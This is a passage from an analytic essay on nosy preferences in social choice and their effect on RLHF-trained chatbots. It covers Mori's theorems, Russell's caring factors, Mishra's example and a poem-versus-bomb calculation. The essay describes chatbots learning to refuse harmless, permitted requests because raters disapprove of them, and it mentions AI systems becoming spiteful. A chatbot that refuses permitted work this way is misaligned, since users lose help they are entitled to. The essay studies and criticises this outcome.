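- **Separability:** people don't care how their own outcome is correlated with other people's. Each person's utility is then a sum, uᵢ(x) = sᵢ(xᵢ) + oᵢ(x₋ᵢ), where sᵢ is the self-regarding part, oᵢ is the other-regarding part and x₋ᵢ lists everyone else's outcomes. A pupil who likes a school only if certain friends go there too would violate this.
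- **Sovereignty:** if two lotteries differ only in what happens to one person, society ranks them as that person does.

It follows that society's utility is a₁s₁(x₁) + … + aₙsₙ(xₙ), where every weight aᵢ is positive. All of the other-regarding parts have gone.

The proof compares two lotteries that give you the same chances and everyone else the same chances, but correlate your outcome with theirs differently. By separability, you are indifferent between the two. The others face the same lottery either way, so by sovereignty society is indifferent too. Society's utility must therefore also split into a part that depends on your outcome and a part that depends on everyone else's, and the same argument works with any other person in your place.

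Next, we can turn one social outcome into another by changing one person's outcome at a time. Each change affects society's utility by an amount that depends only on whose outcome changed and how, so society's utility is a sum of separate functions, one for each person. Sovereignty requires your function to rank all lotteries over your own outcomes exactly as you do. Two expected-utility functions that agree on every lottery can differ only in zero point and unit, so your function is your own self-regarding utility times a positive number, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

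For Prude and Lewd, any positive weights put "Lewd reads" above "no one reads", and "no one reads" above "Prude reads". The basic theorem assumes that every combination of individual outcomes is possible, but Prude and Lewd can't both read because there is only one copy of the book. Mori extends the theorem to any case where one can get from each possible outcome to every other by changing one person's outcome at a time. This case qualifies because one can go from "Lewd reads" to "no one reads" to "Prude reads", and back the same way.

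Mori openly gives up the weak Pareto principle to get this result. Sovereignty is a far stronger demand than Sen's minimal liberalism, because it gives everyone control over every choice that affects only them, including choices about risk. It would rule out making a car passenger wear a seat belt for their own good. Mori acknowledges that readers who think preferences about others should count can treat the theorem as a reason to reject sovereignty.

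In some situations, sovereignty has no effect. If three people must share out three houses, nobody's house can change without somebody else's changing, so no choice affects only one person. The same is true of marriage, so sovereignty doesn't settle whom Edwin or Angelina should marry.

### Opinions about others can still set the weights

Mori's first theorem doesn't determine the weights. In a second theorem, Mori derives them from how people compare one another's interests. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol compare a better flat for Ann with a better job for Bob. Ann thinks her flat matters four times as much as Bob's job, Carol thinks it matters twice as much, and Bob thinks they matter equally. Society then uses the geometric mean of the three ratios, the cube root of 4 × 2 × 1, which is 2, so Ann's flat counts twice as much as Bob's job.

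Mori proved that, with at least three people, only this method meets three conditions: if everyone has the same preferences, society adopts them; it doesn't matter who holds which view; and when a choice affects only some people, society considers only preferences about those people. The proof also assumes that everyone's concern for others follows what those others want for themselves, so it doesn't cover people like Prude.

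Mori recognises that prejudice can enter through these weights. In a milder version of Williams's town, 1,000 people belong to the majority and 10 to the minority. Members of the majority wish the minority well, but give the same benefit only a hundredth as much importance when it goes to a minority member. The minority values everyone equally. Society then gives the majority's interests 100^(1000/1010), or about 95.5, times as much weight. It still wouldn't expel the minority merely to please the majority, because that would harm the minority without improving anyone's own outcome. But if the majority wanted the minority's houses, society would take a house worth 100 units to its owner and give it to someone in the majority who valued it at 2. Dworkin's Sarah would also benefit from this method, since, as Mori notes, people with many friends or large families could get more weight. Mori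 suggests that this may justify courts and constitutions that respond less directly to what people want.

### Keeping the Pareto principle

The opposite choice is to keep the Pareto principle and examine the consequences for liberty. In *The Ethical Mirror*, Eden and Piacquadio (2025) found that a society that follows the principle must closely reflect its members' ethical views. As Mori describes their model, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, which depends on their own consumption, and an other-regarding part, which depends on everyone's consumption. If society's welfare rises whenever any person's utility rises, the other-regarding parts determine almost all of society's ranking. For example, people's dislike of inequality among strangers tightly limits how much society can dislike inequality. Eden and Piacquadio also found that if people are paternalistic about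 each other's choices, society must be paternalistic too.

Other-regarding preferences can dominate a sum because so many people can hold them. Suppose you would gain 1 unit from reading a book, and a million strangers would each lose one hundred-thousandth of a unit because they think it is bad for you. Their losses add up to 10 units, so the total is higher if you don't read it, even though none of the strangers wishes you harm or cares very much.

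## What should an AI that aggregates human values do with them?

Companies that build AI chatbots already combine the preferences of many people, and some of those preferences are nosy. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps. First, people choose the reply they prefer from pairs of replies to the same prompt. Developers then fit a "reward model" to these choices, so it gives higher scores to the kinds of reply people chose. Finally, they train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

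The person who rates a reply is usually not the person who asked for it. Someone paid to compare two answers about contraception probably isn't looking for advice on it. If they mark down the franker answer because they think people shouldn't ask about it, they express a preference about what somebody else reads. A reward model trained on these ratings learns this preference along with preferences for accuracy and good grammar.

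The method also loses information about how much people care. Suppose ten people compare helping a user with refusing, and only the user chooses helping. In the standard reward model, if one reply scores d points more than another, the odds that a person picks it are e^d to 1. The odds for helping are 1 to 9, so d is ln(1/9), or about −2.2. Helping therefore scores about 2.2 points less than refusing, and the chatbot learns to refuse. The gap would be the same if the answer mattered a hundred times more to the user than to the other nine. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that pooling many raters' choices like this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it.

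Some ratings don't express a preference. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters often have no real opinion about greetings or routine facts and give a score only because the task requires one. A low rating for a stranger's harmless question could therefore come from moral disapproval or from a rater just trying to finish the work.

### Gabriel's objection and Russell's thumb on the scales

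In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considered an AI that infers people's preferences from their behaviour and acts on them. One objection was that people have preferences about each other's sexuality and private behaviour, and counting these automatically could restrict others' freedom. Some people also want to see others fail. Better information wouldn't fix this because, as Gabriel notes, drawing on Hume, a well-informed and perfectly logical person can still want to hurt someone. Gabriel concluded that designers need some further standard, and that people who disagree about morality need a fair way to choose it.

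The computer scientist Stuart Russell lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the open problems in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, citing Harsanyi. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, offers a partial answer. In Russell's model, Alice's utility is her own well-being, a, plus a "caring factor" C_AB times Bob's well-being, b. Bob's utility is b plus C_BA times a. A robot that maximises the sum of their utilities therefore maximises

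(1 + C_BA)a + (1 + C_AB)b.

The weight on Bob's well-being depends on how Alice feels about him. If she is indifferent, it is 1. If she cares about him half as much as about herself (a caring factor of 0.5), it is 1.5. If her caring factor is −1, the weight is zero, and if her caring factor is lower still, the robot does best by hurting Bob. Milder ill will from many people can have the same effect, since ten people who each have a caring factor of −0.1 towards Bob would also bring his weight down to zero.

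Russell agrees with Harsanyi that designers can reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" and ignore sadism and malice. Russell is less sure about envy and pride, which are much more common and may be essential to self-respect. They are also hard to separate from affection. Suppose one Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 for Bob from affection, but envy takes off 0.3. Another Alice has only 0.2 from affection and no envy. Both behave as if their caring factor were 0.2. A robot designed to ignore envy should give Bob's well-being a weight of 1.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, but it can't distinguish the two from Alice's behaviour.

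The model also leaves out a common kind of nosiness. A neighbour who thinks nobody should read blasphemous books may wish you well in every other respect. They object to what you do, so ignoring negative caring factors wouldn't remove the objection.

Developers could apply a similar filter to the training data. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that could select for spite. This is meant to stop AI systems from becoming spiteful themselves, but developers would have the same difficulty working out why a rater made a choice.

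### Two raters and a political party

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Sen's theorem to RLHF directly. In Mishra's example, two raters rank three outputs about a political party, X:

1. X is fascist.
2. X is not fascist.
3. X has a complicated agenda that fits neither description.

Rater A ranks three outputs 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3, and that this clashes with the Pareto principle.

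But the ranking 2, 3, 1 respects the only preference A and B share, which is for output 3 over output 1. Mishra's text also lets B decide both pairs, although Sen's condition requires that two people each have the right to decide a pair. Letting A decide between outputs 1 and 3 wouldn't create a conflict either, because A and B rank those two the same way.

To get a conflict with A deciding between 1 and 3, and B between 2 and 3, B's ranking has to be 1, 2, 3:

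| | A's ranking | B's ranking | Both prefer | The group must rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra's example | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 over 1 | 2 above 3, 3 above 1 |
| Corrected example | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 over 2 | 3 above 1, 1 above 2, 2 above 3 |

The corrected rankings have the same form as Prude's and Lewd's, but they change what B wants. Mishra's B wants to defend the party, whereas the corrected B would most like to call it fascist and prefers any blunt verdict to a hedged one.

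Even with corrected rankings, if a chatbot gives everyone the same answer about party X, a right for A or B to choose that answer would not be liberal in Craven's sense. The answer isn't a private matter for either of them, and neither has a better claim than anyone else to decide what millions of people read about a political party.

Replies written for one person fit the theorem much better. Suppose Prude and Lewd use the same assistant, and each can choose whether it writes them erotic stories. Prude says no and Lewd says yes. If they are as nosy as before, both would prefer that Prude get the stories and Lewd go without. An assistant that respects their choices violates the Pareto principle, but few people would want it to send Prude erotica instead.

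Mishra concludes that any AI built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and recommends building models for narrower groups. Sen's theorem doesn't prove this, because it shows only that some possible sets of rankings produce a conflict, not how often real users have such rankings. A developer can also avoid the contradiction by giving up the Pareto principle in such cases, as Mori does. The case for narrower models therefore depends on how much people actually disagree.

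### The poem and the bomb

Developers would be making a mistake if they removed all nosy preferences, even if those preferences cause trouble. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, shows why. It defines a preference as nosy if the person who holds it cares about outcomes that affect others, not just themselves. Its examples include not wanting other people to see bomb-making instructions, not wanting AI systems to deceive users, and wanting others to be treated fairly. By this definition, nearly every safety rating is nosy, so removing nosy preferences would leave developers with almost no ratings to teach a chatbot not to lie to people or help them build bombs.

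The chapter later defines nosiness more narrowly, as caring about others' choices "for your own sake". It contrasts this with paternalism, which it earlier listed as an example of nosiness. A filter based on the narrower definition would discard fewer preferences, but applying it means finding out whether a rater objects for their own sake or for the other person's.

Counting nosy preferences can make a chatbot refuse when it should help. Suppose an adult asks a chatbot to help write a blasphemous poem that no one else will read. The help is worth 4 units to the user, but nine raters dislike the idea, and each rates it at −1. The total is 4 − 9 = −5, so a chatbot that follows the sum refuses. If developers ignore the raters' nosy preferences, the total is 4 and the chatbot helps.

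Now suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the ratings are the same as before. The chatbot again refuses if it adds up all the ratings and helps if it leaves out the nosy preferences. No formula that uses only these ratings can treat the two requests differently.

The ratings leave out the people the bomb might kill. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the instructions lead to an attack in which the victims lose 1,000 units. The expected loss is 10 units, which outweighs the user's gain of 4 even without counting the raters' preferences. The filter wouldn't remove this loss, because not wanting to be blown up is a preference about one's own life.

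| What counts | Poem | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| User and raters | 4 − 9 = −5, refuse | 4 − 9 = −5, refuse |
| User only | +4, help | +4, help |
| User and possible victims | +4, help | 4 − 10 = −6, refuse |

Adding up all the ratings gives the right answer about the bomb only by luck. With three raters instead of nine, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1, and the chatbot would explain how to build the bomb. Counting possible victims doesn't depend on how many raters a company hires, but it requires an estimate of the danger. With these numbers, the chatbot should refuse whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.4%.

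### Who decides what is private?

Developers can handle nosy ratings in several ways. Each requires someone to decide which ratings should count, and some require much more knowledge of people's motives than others.

| Approach | Who draws the line | What the system must know about motives |
|---|---|---|
| Count every rating | Whoever hires and instructs the raters | Nothing |
| Filter by content | Whoever lists the private matters | Nothing |
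| Filter by motive | Whoever decides which motives are unacceptable | Why each rater made each choice |
| Personalise within shared limits | Whoever sets the limits | Little about raters' motives, but a lot about each user's preferences |
| Treat ratings as evidence | Whoever sets the standards for good replies | Whether a rater is reporting a harm or expressing distaste |

Counting every rating is not neutral, because it gives a lot of influence to whoever hires the raters. Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because labour there was cheap. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters with the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, so that they better represent everyone the system affects. That would be fairer, but if a society is prejudiced, a representative panel would share its prejudices.

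A filter based on content is simple to apply once somebody has listed the private matters, but a topic alone doesn't settle whether a request is private. A question about poisons could come from a novelist or a poisoner. A filter based on motive is more precise in principle, but a rater's click doesn't reveal a motive. The rater who marked down the poem might hate blasphemy, worry about the user, or think the poem was bad. Developers could ask for reasons, but raters who knew that distaste didn't count would have an incentive to describe their distaste as concern.

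*Aggregation* explains that Community Notes, a system for adding context to social media posts, estimates how much of each rating comes from ideological agreement between the rater and the note, then selects notes that still rate highly after adjusting for this. It does so without asking about motives. A similar method could reduce the influence of a nosy preference that only one political camp holds, but it would do much less to protect a small minority whom both camps dislike.

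### Personal replies within shared limits

Giving different users different replies removes many disputes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of raters who split 60 to 40 between direct answers and carefully caveated ones. Training on the pooled ratings gives everyone direct answers, although the chatbot could easily give each group the kind it prefers.

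Gârbacea would let users choose things that mainly affect themselves, such as tone and level of detail. Behaviour that affects others, including safety and factual accuracy, would stay the same for everyone. This is close to Mill's harm principle. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a number of commentators have implicitly appealed to that principle in setting limits on AI.

Almost any approach can handle the easy cases, but the poem is a harder one. Gârbacea puts sensitive and value-laden topics in a middle category, where personalisation requires safeguards such as transparency and user control. That category contains most of what nosy people object to. The shared limits also cover content that could harm the users themselves, so they are partly paternalistic. Gârbacea wants people to set the limits through open deliberation and be able to contest them, but people can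 argue for their nosy preferences there too.

Personalisation reduces privacy because the system has to learn a user's choices to protect them from other people's opinions. Gârbacea warns that systems can infer political views, health conditions and sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences. A user might reasonably prefer a slightly prudish chatbot to one that keeps a record of their preferences.

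### Ratings as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers misunderstand what raters are doing. A rater who follows instructions to choose the less harmful reply is judging the replies against a standard, much as a dog show judge picks the dog that best fits the breed, even if the judge would rather own a different one. The rating is evidence about which reply better meets the standard, and developers don't have to treat it as a vote.

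This handles the poem and the bomb well. Raters who give the bomb instructions low ratings are reporting that somebody could get hurt, and one report from a rater who knows chemistry may deserve more weight than eight from raters who don't. When raters give the poem low ratings, developers can ask who would be hurt. If the only answer is that some people dislike blasphemy, developers can set the ratings aside without deciding whether those people are malicious.

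The standard still has to exclude distaste, or raters will call blasphemy harmful. Raters can also miss real harms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters don't recognise antisemitic tropes, training on their judgements will produce a system that causes harm. They suggest choosing raters from among the people most directly affected or, where disagreement is serious, giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. The second rule would let the most offended rater veto the poem. It is safe only if it is limited to people whose own interests are at stake, but applying that limit requires already being able to tell harm from distaste, which the rule was supposed to help with.

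Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone affected negotiate the standards, on terms that each could reasonably accept. They add that people often don't need to agree, because each can use an AI system that suits their own goals when that use does very little harm to others. A neighbour who is offended by someone's use will reply that the harm isn't small, so the negotiators must decide whether offence counts as harm.

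Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, likewise treats preferences as evidence about how AI should behave, but not as the final standard, because popular support doesn't make a discriminatory policy just. Neuman notes that people may complain that a model resisting a common prejudice fails to represent human values, and in one sense they will be correct.

Developers already make some of these distinctions in their published rules. Anthropic told its Claude models, in the constitution it published for them in January 2026, to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. When a legal activity endangers only the user, the models should generally favour the user's autonomy. When a request could harm others, they should consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message, and some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse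 them. This resembles the calculation for the bomb. If one sender in a million would misuse the help, a gain of 4 units for the typical user justifies helping unless the harm would exceed 4 million units.

In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI aimed to maximise users' autonomy where safe and feasible. It barred models from giving detailed instructions for activities that could harm people or property, and from writing erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts. The restriction on erotica is harder to justify by harm to third parties when an adult wants a story to read alone.

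### Wishes that survive reflection

Perhaps an AI should act on what people would want after thinking it through, rather than on what they want now. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to put such an abstract principle into practice.

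Reflection would remove some nosy wishes. The neighbour who doesn't want you to read a novel because it will frighten you would drop the objection if they learned that you enjoy being frightened. Someone ashamed of their spite might lose it by becoming more like the person they wish to be. But the moralist might know all the facts, think for a thousand years and still believe that nobody should read blasphemous books. Gabriel's point about informed preferences applies here too.

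Yudkowsky's requirement that people agree offers some protection, because your wish to read the book conflicts with the moralist's. He also thought blocking an action should be easier than getting one approved. That makes the AI less likely to take your book away, but it doesn't give you a right to the book.

The protection is weaker if the AI settles disagreements by adding up people's utilities. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that it should. If the preferences of both the people and the AI are consistent enough for expected-utility theory, an AI that always follows unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. A commenter adds that extrapolation would presumably come before aggregation. If reflection didn't change Prude's and Lewd's preferences, such an AI, weighting them equally, would give the book to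 Prude based on the earlier numbers.

Another commenter asked whether the AI should also avoid making anyone worse off than they would be without it. Someone replied that this would protect a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave, since freeing the slave makes the kidnapper worse off. Someone else hoped that people who had time to reflect and grow wouldn't have such preferences. That may be true of most people, but the ten people in Williams's town would need it to be true of nearly all their neighbours.
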